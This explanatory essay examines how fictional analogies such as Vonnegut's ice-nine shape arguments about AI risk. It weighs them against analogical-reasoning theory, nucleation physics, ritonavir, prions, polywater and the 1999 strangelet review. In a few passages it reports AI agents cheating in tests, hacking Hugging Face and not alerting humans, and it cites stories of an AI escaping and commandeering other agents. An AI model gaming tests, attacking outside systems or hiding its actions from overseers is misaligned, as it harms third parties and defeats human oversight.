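# Fictional cautionary analogies in the AI safety debate: ice-nine and other stories of uncontrollable technology

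## How a cautionary story enters an argument about risk

A cautionary analogy uses one case, real or invented, to warn about another. People who worry about dangerous technology often take the first case from fiction. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether scientists will eventually discover technologies that are trivial to make and threaten civilization. He calls these "recipes for ruin", and his fictional examples include ice-nine, the form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963) that turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine.

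A cautionary analogy compares a source, the case it starts from, with a target, the case the speaker wants to warn about. Nielsen's source is ice-nine, a crystal in a novel, and his target is any technology that would let one person with the right knowledge do civilization-scale damage.

When applied to artificial intelligence, a cautionary story usually warns of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, or misuse, in which people do harm with a system that may be working as designed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) covers both, under the headings "rogue AIs" and "malicious use", along with competitive races and failures inside organizations.

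Both dangers have recent examples. An opinion piece in The Indian Express, *AI's real danger is not the future*, recounts how hundreds of AI agents cheated in OpenAI's tests in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for collaborating on AI, and how none of them alerted a human. As for misuse, the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines, so we can't tell from the request alone what the person wanted.

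A cautionary story can draw attention to the wrong danger. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental problem with artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would confer and the way it would lower the barriers to making dangerous things. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the risk altogether. A warning that relies on a robot uprising invites that mistake. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that Hollywood films with malevolent machines have often derailed the debate, because serious writers on the subject worry more about AI that is indifferent to people than about AI that hates them.

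### Four jobs for a story

Sometimes a story only illustrates a claim that the speaker defends on other grounds. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of the paperclip maximizer, an AI follows an order to make paperclips until it has converted all life on Earth into them. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) describes the story as a deliberately absurd way of making a point about badly chosen goals. O'Connell was not persuaded by the argument. But to refute it, a critic has to challenge the claim about goals, because the argument doesn't depend on the product being paperclips.

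A story can also suggest a possibility that nobody in the discussion had considered. *A Map of the Nanoworld* credits novelists with raising questions about nanotechnology that other groups sometimes took up later. Once somebody begins to check an idea, its origin no longer matters, and some ideas turn out to be doubtful. One of the paper's examples is a Michael Crichton novel about deadly swarms of self-replicating micro-robots, which the paper says may not be feasible with present nanotechnology.

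An argument depends more on a story when the speaker uses it as a premise, treating the plot as an account of what happens. The Townhall column *What's the Worst AI Could Do?* (2026) presents the novel *Carbon Zero*, in which an AI agent escapes and commandeers other agents, as a guide to where the technology might lead the United States, and rests much of its case on the novelist's doctorate in computer science. The doctorate is a reason to listen to the novelist's views on AI, but it doesn't make his plot evidence of what AI will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, calls this kind of inference "generalization from fictional evidence."

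A writer can easily slip from using a story to suggest what might happen to using it as a premise about what will happen. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) proposes to take science fiction "as our guide" to AI and recommends certain novels for the range of outcomes they let a reader imagine. That is a sensible use of novels, but the column's subtitle tells readers to get ready for consequences that a science fiction writer has "foreseen", which treats the novels as a forecast.

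Finally, a cautionary story can move people to act. In Scientific American's *Deadly 'reverse' cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them*, a scientist describes a spreading outbreak, remarks that it sounds like a science fiction film, and then turns to a call the scientist and 37 colleagues had made to halt work on mirror bacteria, cells built from mirror images of life's ordinary molecules. Campaigners on AI feel the lack of a similar story. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to AI development, said he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, who calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit. He may well be right about the recruiting, but a story that attracts employees can still describe a real danger,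 so his stronger charge, that the arguments are unsound, needs separate support.

### Intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories that work on the listener in this way "intuition pumps". In the chapter *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett (1996) recalls that he coined the term as a put-down of John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle wanted to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and Dennett replied that the thought experiment was not a proper argument.

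He later took a more favorable view of intuition pumps. He also counts Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among them, and knows of no philosopher who considers either a logically sound argument. They last because they are vivid and structure the way people think about a problem, but they have no conclusion. "They're not arguments, they're stories", he says, and people can use them well or badly.

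To tell the difference, Dennett varies a story's details and checks whether the intuition survives. He took the idea from Douglas Hofstadter, who thought of the settings in a thought experiment as knobs that one can turn, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett tries this on a story about "Mr. Puppet", a man whom scientists designed to be a kind of psychopath. Mr. Puppet commits a crime, and the story's inventors ask readers to agree that he isn't responsible for it. Dennett calls this a bad intuition pump, and the first detail he points to is the scientists' evil intent. A reader can change that detail alone by supposing that an unlucky childhood gave the man exactly the same character. If the urge to excuse him is then weaker, it owed much to the scientists' intent.

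In *Cat's Cradle*, the feeling that one careless moment could end the world depends on the melting point Vonnegut chose for ice-nine. He set it at 45.8 °C, which is hotter than any ocean, so a chip that falls into the sea freezes it. If the melting point were −10 °C, the chip would melt.

The reviewer in Times Higher Education objects that the word "intuition" in Dennett's label makes thought experiments sound like little more than hunches, when they often appeal to conceptual truths or to a person's fundamental commitments. That defence works for the Chinese room, which concerns what understanding is, but less well for ice-nine, because we cannot learn how water freezes by reflecting on concepts.

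### The form of an argument by analogy

Some speakers want more than an intuition. They claim that because something happened in the source, something similar will happen in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form, which in simplified letters looks like this:

1. The source and the target share features A and B.
2. The source also has feature C.
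3. So the target probably has C, or something like it.

The conclusion of an analogy never follows with certainty. Some speakers use an analogy to argue that the conclusion is likely. Others argue only that it deserves investigation, as Joseph Priestley did when he reasoned from gravity to a law of electrical attraction that nobody had yet confirmed. Nielsen's mention of ice-nine is a modest example of this second use, and he doesn't estimate how likely a real counterpart is.

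Listeners tend to take the third step on their own. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, once people have matched up two cases, they carry over to the target any connected features it still lacks, and these inferences can be wrong. Someone who accepts that AI is like ice-nine in one respect, for example that copies of it can spread, may also conclude that the spread would be unstoppable, although nobody argued for that.

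The number of similarities doesn't determine whether an analogy is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same color as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same color flock together, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments also gather in groups. An extra similarity can even make the conclusion less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so ancient Mars was probably more hospitable.

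The better test is based on what produces C. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected to C, the feature one wants to infer, and that no essential part of that connection be known to fail in the target. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. When they found that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed Hesse's test. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows more kinds of connection, so it also covers mathematics, where the link may be a proof. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and C, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

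Two neighbours, for example, own houses by the same builder, with the same green front door and the same kind of drain in the cellar floor. In a storm, the street sewer backs up through one drain and floods that cellar. The other owner has good reason to worry because both houses have the same kind of drain; the matching doors are irrelevant. That argument would fail if the other owner's drain had a valve that stops water from flowing backwards.

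Hesse's causal condition is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as crooked direction and a sulphurous smell, and inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attract laboratory electricity. His reasoning was respectable even though he knew of no causal link between the shared properties and the attraction to points. He then called for an experiment, which is how a loose analogy ought to be followed up. With a technology that might end civilization, nobody can run the full experiment and learn from the result, so an argument by analogy depends much more on knowing the mechanism.

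### Invented and historical sources

Suppose the flooded cellar had been in a novel. The second owner could still learn something from it, for instance that cellar drains are worth checking. But the sewer in the novel backs up because the novelist wrote that it does, and the owner would have to ask a plumber whether real sewers behave that way. Bartha's first condition requires a clear connection in the source, which any fiction writer can invent. The invented connection supports a conclusion about the world only if evidence from outside the story shows that such a connection exists.

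In the same talk where he mentions ice-nine, Nielsen also discusses real cases, including Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of 1954. The physicists who calculated its yield missed a reaction pathway, and the bomb released 15 megatonnes instead of 5. Castle Bravo shows that competent specialists can overlook a dangerous reaction, which *Cat's Cradle* can't show because it is fiction.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a recent online essay, applies this approach to AI by pairing thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence with past events. One is the British colonization of Australia, in which a society with stronger technology and organization seized land from small, dispersed Aboriginal communities and treated their institutions as negligible. The essay infers that a far more capable AI could similarly lock in its own goals and disregard human interests.

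Colonial history shows, as no novel could, that a stronger party can arrive, take control of what matters, and leave the weaker party unable to undo it. Bartha's second condition is harder to meet. The settlers were people who wanted land and had the means to take it, and a critic can fairly ask what in an AI system corresponds to that desire and what corresponds to those means. Answering these questions requires evidence about AI systems, which the colonial record doesn't contain.

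Compiling precedents for disaster also introduces selection bias, because the list leaves out predicted disasters that never happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) collects popular predictions that nuclear war, overpopulation or resource depletion would soon destroy civilization, none of which has come true. The essay concedes that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. Its record also mixes false alarms with warnings that people heeded, which can look like false alarms afterwards. Nielsen, for example, grew up expecting great suffering from the ozone hole, among other things, but points out that governments responded with the Vienna and Montreal protocols. He doubts that such responses would be enough against a sufficiently powerful technology that individuals could easily make.

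The best historical source for a warning about AI is an event that involves AI, because it differs less from the danger being warned about. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, shows that AI agents can coordinate in an attack on an outside company without alerting the people testing them, so writers no longer need a novel or a colonial army to make that point. Arguing from there to human extinction takes several more steps, and writers still use stories for those.

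## Ice-nine: the novel, the physics and real materials that behave like it

Ice-nine is easier to check than most cautionary stories because the disaster depends on freezing, which physicists understand well. Part of what Vonnegut described is real. A speck of a more stable crystal can convert a large amount of a less stable one, and in 1998 this took an HIV drug off the market. But nobody has found a form of ice that could do the same to the sea. If one existed, the sea would heat up as it froze, which doesn't happen in the novel.

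### The plot of *Cat's Cradle*

The narrator, a writer, is collecting material about the day the United States bombed Hiroshima. His research leads him to the children and colleagues of the late Felix Hoenikker, a physicist who in the novel helped create the atomic bomb. He learns that a Marine general once complained to Hoenikker that soldiers kept getting stuck in mud. Hoenikker treated the complaint as a puzzle, and his answer was ice-nine. One grain of it would turn a whole swamp solid.

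Hoenikker made some ice-nine before he died. His three children divided it, kept the chips in thermos flasks and later gave them up for private reasons. Frank, the elder son, gave a piece to "Papa" Monzano, the dictator of the Caribbean island of San Lorenzo, and became a major general there. Angela apparently used hers to get a husband. Newt, the younger son, had an affair with a dancer who was a Soviet agent sent to steal ice-nine.

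Monzano, who is dying of cancer, kills himself by swallowing his piece of ice-nine, and his body freezes solid. During an air show, a malfunctioning plane crashes into his palace, and the body falls into the sea. The world's seas, rivers and groundwater turn to ice-nine, and tornadoes follow. The narrator survives in a bunker and comes out to find that the remaining islanders have killed themselves by touching ice-nine to their mouths.

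The novel's plot depends on two claims, that one chip of the right crystal could turn every ocean solid and that a catastrophe can happen without anyone intending it. The general just wanted firm ground, and Hoenikker wanted something to think about. Physics can test only the first claim. Vonnegut drew on his workplace for the characters.

### Where Vonnegut got the idea

Most accounts trace ice-nine to General Electric's research laboratory in Schenectady, New York, but they differ on who thought of it. Vonnegut's own version, quoted in Science Fiction Biology (2011), credits Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the company. When H. G. Wells visited in the 1930s, Langmuir had to entertain him and suggested a story about a form of ice that was stable at room temperature. Wells never used the idea. After both men had died, Vonnegut says, he thought, "Finders, keepers—the idea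 is mine." Scientific American's *Kurt Vonnegut's Ice-Nine* (2007) also credits Langmuir, relying on an article in the Journal of Chemical Education.

The dates don't quite fit Vonnegut's version. Langmuir died in 1957, but according to *The Invention of Kurt Vonnegut* (FSG Work in Progress, 2015), Vonnegut completed a very early draft, titled "Ice-9", while working at General Electric, which he left in 1951. The draft is better evidence than an anecdote told years later. He may still have waited for Langmuir's death before publishing, since the novel came out in 1963.

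The same article gives much of the credit to Vonnegut's older brother Bernard, a chemist at the laboratory, who had recommended him for a job in its publicity department. FSG Work in Progress reports that Bernard had begun working on weather control shortly before Kurt arrived in 1947. A colleague had found that dry ice would make the moisture in a cloud condense, and Bernard found that silver iodide could make rain too. The novel describes ice-nine just as Bernard had explained his own invention to his brother. The World's *Kurt Vonnegut and the Rainmakers* (2017) also traces the novel to this research, which the company conducted with the military. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library, the group hoped to control the weather fully, for civilian and military purposes.

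The two versions are compatible. Bernard was Langmuir's junior colleague, and he told his brother the story about Wells.

Other stories circulated among scientists. *Cat's Cradle and Ice-Nine*, a letter to Physics Today (Cahen, 1986), mentions an obituary of the crystal specialist Alan Holden that connected the novel with a compound called ethylene diamine tartrate. Cahen had also heard that Bernard was behind a wartime scheme to solidify the liquid glycerine the Germans needed for explosives by dropping glycerine crystals into their storage tanks. This story is hearsay, but the scheme relies on the same physics as ice-nine.

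Vonnegut also based much of Hoenikker's character on Langmuir. Mental Floss' *15 Things You Might Not Know About Cat’s Cradle* quotes a 1977 interview in which Vonnegut recalls that Langmuir once left a tip under his plate after his wife served him breakfast, a detail Vonnegut says he put in the book. He also gave Hoenikker Langmuir's indifference to who might use his research. So the novel's claim about people has some basis in observation, though one chemist is weak evidence about scientists in general.

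### Metastability and seeds

Bernard's cloud seeding worked because water can stay liquid below 0 °C. Physicists call such water metastable, meaning it is stable against small disturbances even though a more stable state, ice, exists. Some metastable materials last indefinitely. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) gives the example of diamond, which is less stable than graphite but doesn't turn into it under everyday conditions.

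Water below 0 °C can stay liquid because the first bit of ice is hard to make. A crystal inside a liquid has a surface, and creating that surface takes energy. Turning liquid into crystal releases energy. In a very small crystal, most of the molecules are at or near the surface, so the cost is larger than the gain. For a spherical crystal of radius r, the energy needed to create it is:

4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg

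Here γ is the energy cost of each square metre of surface between crystal and liquid. Δg is the energy released when a cubic metre of liquid turns into crystal. (Strictly, both are free energies, which also take account of changes in disorder.) The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with its cube, so the total rises at first, peaks at r = 2γ/Δg, and then falls. A crystal smaller than this critical radius tends to dissolve, and a larger one tends to grow. The height of the peak is the nucleation barrier:

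16πγ³ / (3Δg²)

Without outside help, only random thermal motion can carry a cluster of molecules over the barrier. The energy scale of that motion is usually given as kT, the absolute temperature T multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k. The chance that a fluctuation reaches an energy E falls as e^(−E/kT), so a barrier of a few kT is easy to cross, while one of several hundred kT is practically impossible to cross.

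For ordinary water 20 °C below freezing, γ is about 0.03 J/m² and Δg is about 2.2 × 10⁷ J/m³, which gives a barrier of about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. At that temperature kT is about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ J, so the barrier is roughly 270 times kT, and the chance that a given fluctuation crosses it is about 1 in 10¹¹⁶. These estimates are rough because γ is hard to measure and the formula cubes it, so a 10 percent error in γ changes the barrier by about 30 percent.

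The critical radius in this example is 2.7 nanometres, the size of a crystal of about 2,600 water molecules. A seed of ice larger than that is already past the peak of this barrier, so if someone drops it into the water, it grows until the liquid runs out or the water warms up.

Water at −20 °C usually freezes because dust or the wall of its container provides a surface that lowers the energy barrier to forming ice. Silver iodide helps ice form in clouds for the same reason. Without such a surface, tiny droplets of pure water stay liquid down to about −38 °C. At that temperature the formula gives a barrier of about 77 kT, which the droplets can evidently cross.

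In Vonnegut's world, all water below 45.8 °C is metastable in this way, and nobody has noticed because there was no seed crystal. This part of the novel is physically sound. It is harder to say whether water could have such a form without anyone having come across it.

### Susskind's objection

In *The Cosmic Landscape*, the physicist Leonard Susskind agrees that Vonnegut's ice-nine is based on a real principle, metastability, but points out that if ice-nine were more stable than water, it would eventually form even without a seed. Earth has had oceans for about four billion years, so on this argument they would have frozen long ago.

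The barrier formula shows how strong the objection is. Suppose ice-nine has the same surface energy, density and latent heat (the heat a substance releases when it freezes) as ordinary ice. Seawater at 4 °C, typical of the deep ocean, is almost 42 degrees below ice-nine's melting point, which makes Δg about 4.0 × 10⁷ J/m³ and the barrier about 73 kT. That is slightly lower than the barrier that pure water droplets cross at −38 °C, so an ocean at 4 °C would have turned to ice-nine almost at once.

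But the result depends heavily on γ. The ocean contains about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each had a trillion chances per second to start a crystal for four and a half billion years, there would be nearly 10⁷⁶ chances in all. Even that many would probably not be enough to cross a barrier much higher than 175 kT. Ice-nine's barrier would be about that high if its surface energy were a third greater than that of ordinary ice. Dust would lower the barrier again, which strengthens Susskind's case. Still, his argument is much stronger against an ice-nine that resembles ordinary ice than against every imaginable form of ice.

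Scientists have found about twenty crystalline forms of ice, and none is stable at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Ice VII is stable at room temperature, but only under very high pressure. The real ice IX shares only its name with Vonnegut's ice-nine and exists only at high pressure and very low temperature.

### The heat that the novel leaves out

Freezing releases heat, which would interrupt the disaster even if ice-nine existed. Suppose again that ice-nine has ordinary ice's latent heat, 334 kJ/kg, and that no heat escapes while the water freezes. Warming a kilogram of water from 20 °C to ice-nine's melting point, 45.8 °C, takes about 108 kJ, which is the heat released when 32 percent of it freezes. At that temperature ice-nine and liquid water can coexist, and freezing continues only as fast as heat leaks away.

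The fraction depends somewhat on the assumptions. It is 28 percent if the latent heat is 334 kJ/kg at 20 °C rather than at the melting point, and ice-nine has the same heat capacity as ordinary ice. For seawater that starts at 4 °C, it is about 52 percent.

Vonnegut couldn't have avoided this by giving ice-nine no latent heat. At a given temperature below the melting point, Δg is roughly proportional to the latent heat, so a form of ice that released no heat would have no tendency to grow.

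Despite the heat released by freezing, about half of the deep ocean would freeze within a short time, and the rest would be slush at 45.8 °C, which is hot enough to kill most sea life. Freezing the rest would take about fifty years, or longer if the atmosphere traps some of the heat. With an average ocean depth of 3.7 km, the remaining water under each square metre of sea would have to give off about 6 × 10¹¹ J. A surface at 45.8 °C radiates about 590 watts per square metre and would absorb perhaps 240 from sunlight, which leaves a net loss of 350.

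The same calculation applies to Monzano. A body at 37 °C is only 8.8 degrees below ice-nine's melting point of 45.8 °C, so about 11 percent of its water would freeze before the rest reached that temperature. He would die, but his body wouldn't freeze solid.

### Ritonavir

The best real counterpart to ice-nine is a drug crystal. Many compounds can crystallize in more than one arrangement, called polymorphs. Sometimes a new, more stable polymorph appears, and afterwards nobody can make the old one by the usual method. Bučar and colleagues review several cases of these "disappearing polymorphs", the most notorious being the drug ritonavir.

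Abbott Laboratories began selling ritonavir, an HIV drug, in 1996 under the name Norvir. It knew of only one crystal form, Form I. The body can't absorb solid ritonavir well, so the capsules contained the drug dissolved in a mixture of alcohol and water. *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* (Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) explains that this solution was almost saturated with Form I. In 1998 a new crystal form, Form II, began to precipitate inside the capsules. It was only about half as soluble as Form I, and the capsules failed their dissolution tests.

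Abbott then found that it could no longer make Form I anywhere Form II had been. According to Bučar and colleagues, a ritonavir solution would crystallize as Form II only if it contained a seed of Form II, but one part per million was enough. Company officials said there had been no early warning and that within five or six weeks Form II had contaminated every place where the product was. Some people speculated that a visitor who had been near Form II could carry it into a clean laboratory. Abbott rebuilt facilities and looked for uncontaminated sites abroad, but eventually gave up on eliminating Form II and tried to work out "how to live in a Form II world."

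Tens of thousands of patients lost access to the capsules. Abbott reformulated the drug and returned it to the market in 1999, after losing more than $250 million in revenue by one estimate.

The source of the first seed is uncertain. Bučar and colleagues describe a likely trigger, a breakdown product of ritonavir whose shape resembles that of the drug molecule in Form II. It may have crystallized when a solution lost some of its solvent, and then served as a template for Form II. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, suggest that grinding or some other mechanical action may instead have produced the first seeds at Abbott, but acknowledge that this would be difficult to verify.

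Other compounds besides ritonavir have developed new crystal forms. Rotigotine, a drug for Parkinson's disease, had only one known form from the 1980s until 2008, when a more stable one appeared in skin patches. A new form of the antidepressant paroxetine appeared at two British sites within a few weeks of each other in late 1984. In *Crystals and Crystal Growing* (1960), Alan Holden and Phylis Singer describe a factory that grew large crystals of ethylene diamine tartrate, the compound mentioned in Holden's obituary. After three years of research and a year of production, a different form, which contains water, appeared in the tanks. It soon spread to a second plant many miles away.

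The existence of the seeds is mostly an inference. In their 1995 review, Jack Dunitz and Bernstein conceded that nobody had directly observed the seeds responsible for such accidents, and in a patent trial over the ulcer drug ranitidine, a lawyer compared belief in airborne seeds to belief in Santa Claus. The inference is still a good one, because even on the largest estimates a seed needs only a few million molecules, so a speck just too small to see could contain as many as ten billion seeds. The air in a working laboratory also contains plenty of dust, some of it from whatever people have been handling there.

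Ritonavir differs from ice-nine in ways that limited the damage. Form II could convert only ritonavir, which exists only where people make or store it. Bučar and colleagues dismiss "universal seeding", the idea that the whole universe might be contaminated, by calculating that one seed per star would take about 100 kg of a typical compound. Where a new form reached several distant places quickly, investigators could trace how it travelled.

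The change was also reversible. Researchers later learned to crystallize Form I under controlled conditions, even in laboratories that had been exposed to Form II. Sacchi and colleagues converted ritonavir in both directions in a ball mill, a machine that grinds powder with hard balls. Form I became Form II within minutes when ground with a little isopropanol, and Form II turned back into Form I after more than two hours of grinding with water. The researchers argue that in needle-shaped crystals only around 40 nanometres in size, surface effects are strong enough to make Form I the more stable of the two.

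### What ritonavir does to Susskind's objection

A more stable crystal form can take years to appear. Form II of Abbott's drug is more stable than Form I by about 2 to 3 kJ/mol at room temperature, according to Iuzzolino and colleagues, yet nobody observed it during years of development and two years of sales. Rotigotine's second form went unobserved for more than two decades. So not having seen a more stable form doesn't prove that none exists. How strong the evidence is depends on the height of the barrier and how many chances there have been to cross it.

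Water has had far more chances than ritonavir. Suppose, generously, that Abbott made 100 tonnes of ritonavir and kept it for four years. The ocean is about 10¹⁶ times heavier and has existed about a billion times longer, so it has had roughly 10²⁵ times as many opportunities. But the chance of crossing a barrier falls exponentially with its height, so a barrier 58 kT higher would cancel that advantage.

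The kind of molecule matters more than the number of chances it has to crystallize. Ritonavir is large and flexible, and part of it has to twist into an awkward shape to fit into Form II. Sacchi and colleagues put the extra energy of that shape at about 30 kJ/mol and the barrier to reaching it at about 90 kJ/mol, some 36 times the thermal energy at room temperature. Few molecules in a solution have the right shape at any moment, so a first crystal of Form II rarely forms. A water molecule has only three atoms and no part that can twist, so the main reason ritonavir's stable form was so slow to appear doesn't apply to water, although water molecules can still be slow to rearrange into a new crystal.

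Ritonavir weakens Susskind's general principle but gives little reason to doubt his conclusion about water. A chemist shouldn't assume that the most stable form of a newly invented compound would have appeared by now. That assumption is much safer for water, though it isn't proven.

Researchers can now use computation to estimate whether a drug has a more stable crystal form, instead of waiting for one to appear. *The Relevance of Crystal Forms in the Pharmaceutical Field* (2022) maintains that the crystallization of Form II could not be predicted, which was true for Abbott because the methods for computing crystal structures were immature in the 1990s. Iuzzolino and colleagues applied current methods to ritonavir and found that the most stable predicted structure matched Form II, 1.62 kJ/mol below Form I. They also estimated that the closest undiscovered competitor in their search had about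 a 2 percent chance of being more stable than Form I and a 0.2 percent chance of being more stable than Form II. They argue that such a result would have prompted experiments and a safer formulation. These methods can't yet predict when a form will appear, because scientists still model nucleation poorly, but Abbott could have acted on a warning that a more stable form existed.

### Prions

Prions can behave in a similar way inside living bodies. They are misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain diseases, including scrapie in sheep and kuru and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in people. Healthy brains contain a normally folded version of the same protein, which misfolds when it meets a prion and can then convert other normal copies.

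In *The Chemistry of Scrapie Infection* (1995), Peter Lansbury and Byron Caughey explored the implications of the "ice 9" metaphor, a reference to Vonnegut's novel. The metaphor suggests that infection is closer to crystallization than to the simple picture in which one misfolded molecule refolds one normal molecule at a time. On that view, the misfolded shape is stable mainly as part of an ordered cluster. The slow step is forming the first cluster, and once a cluster is large enough, other molecules join it easily.

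The metaphor gets this right. Prion disease can begin without infection if a first cluster happens to form, but this is rare. Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease strikes only one or two people per million each year, and most cases have no known outside cause. An infected animal or person receives ready-made seeds and so skips the slow formation of a first cluster. Susskind's "sooner or later" is therefore literally true of prions, but most people die before it would happen.

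The metaphor is less helpful for understanding how far prions can spread. Unlike ice-nine in the sea, which can reach all the water by direct contact, a prion in one brain has no direct path to the next. The process sustains itself inside a brain, but people can stop an epidemic by closing off the route between brains. Kuru spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea because they ate their dead relatives at funerals, and the epidemic died out after they gave up the practice, though slowly, because the disease can take decades to develop. Prions also depend on the host's own protein. Mice bred without it don't get scrapie, and a prion from one species often converts another species' protein poorly.

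### Polywater

In the late 1960s, scientists briefly thought they might have found a form of water like ice-nine. In 1961 the Soviet physicist Nikolai Fedyakin had condensed water in very thin quartz tubes and obtained an unusual liquid. Boris Derjaguin, who directed a laboratory in Moscow, improved the method and measured the product. It stayed liquid down to −40 °C or lower, boiled at 150 °C or higher, was 10 to 20 percent denser than water and flowed like syrup. Western researchers began studying it after Derjaguin presented the work in England in 1966. Some thought the water molecules had linked into long chains or networks, and the substance became known as polywater. By 1969 newspapers were writing about a "polywater gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

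That year F. J. Donahoe, of Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned in a letter to *Nature* that polywater might grow at the expense of natural water. If it did, a small amount that escaped from a laboratory could convert the water on Earth. He called it the most dangerous material on the planet and wanted scientists to treat it that way until they had positive evidence that it was safe.

His demand was reasonable if one accepted his premises. If a liquid that boils at a higher temperature than water were really pure water in another arrangement, it would probably be more stable than ordinary water, and Vonnegut had described a more stable form that can seed itself. But other scientists doubted that such a liquid existed, because if polywater was more stable, Earth's water should have turned into it already. This is Susskind's objection again, and it is much stronger here than for a substance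 like ritonavir, because Fedyakin had needed only water vapour and quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth. If water could cross the barrier in a thin tube in Kostroma, it should have done so countless times in wet sand. Defenders of particle accelerators later gave a similar answer to fears about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

The physicist Richard Feynman joked that if polywater existed, there would be an animal that drank water, excreted polywater and lived on the energy difference. This adds to Susskind's objection. Water may never cross a high energy barrier by chance alone, but living things make enzymes, which lower such barriers, and natural selection would have favoured any organism that found a way to use so much free energy.

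Chemical analysis showed that polywater was ordinary water containing impurities. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs reported that their samples contained large amounts of sodium and chlorine. Rousseau then collected his own sweat after a game of handball and found that its infrared spectrum closely resembled that of polywater. Other analyses found silica and various biological substances. Dissolved impurities lower water's freezing point and raise its boiling point, so contamination explained the measurements. When researchers repeated the experiments with thoroughly cleaned glassware, the strange properties disappeared. In August 1973 Derjaguin and his colleague N. V. Churaev wrote in *Nature* that the properties came from impurities.

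## Strangelets at Brookhaven: an ice-nine comparison that led to a safety review

In 1999, a physicist used ice-nine to describe a disaster that he considered implausible. Within weeks, newspapers were asking whether a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. They concluded that it would not, but critics spent most of the next decade disputing how certain anyone could be about this.

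### From a reader's letter to a safety review

Physicists built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, recreating the hot soup of particles that existed just after the Big Bang. Scientific American ran an article about the machine in March 1999. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, worried readers flooded the magazine with mail.

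The July issue carried a letter from one of them, Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collisions could create tiny black holes that would consume the planet. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible. But he also brought up strangelets, hypothetical particles that might swallow ordinary matter. According to Mirsky, in *End of the World [1999 Edition]*, he called that danger only "not plausible". Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, report that Wilczek compared strangelets to "ice-9", and they suspect his comment caused the alarm.

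On 18 July the Sunday Times of London published "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The next day Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, announced that responsible scientists had examined the matter and found "no chance" of disaster, as Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* reported at the time, but his review panel had not yet reported. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the panel finished by the end of September and found no reason to delay the machine. Its members were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, whom *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls the "inadvertent rabble-rouser". All four knew the physics, but none came from outside the field, and one had already published his opinion.

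### How a strangelet could grow

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark, and a strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so tightly packed quarks have to fill states of increasingly high energy. A third kind of quark adds more low-energy states, and the resulting drop in energy might outweigh the strange quark's extra mass. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

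If Witten was right, ordinary nuclei are metastable, like the water in *Cat's Cradle*. They survive because turning only a few of their quarks into strange quarks raises their energy, so many would have to change at once. A strangelet would already be past that barrier, so it could act as a seed.

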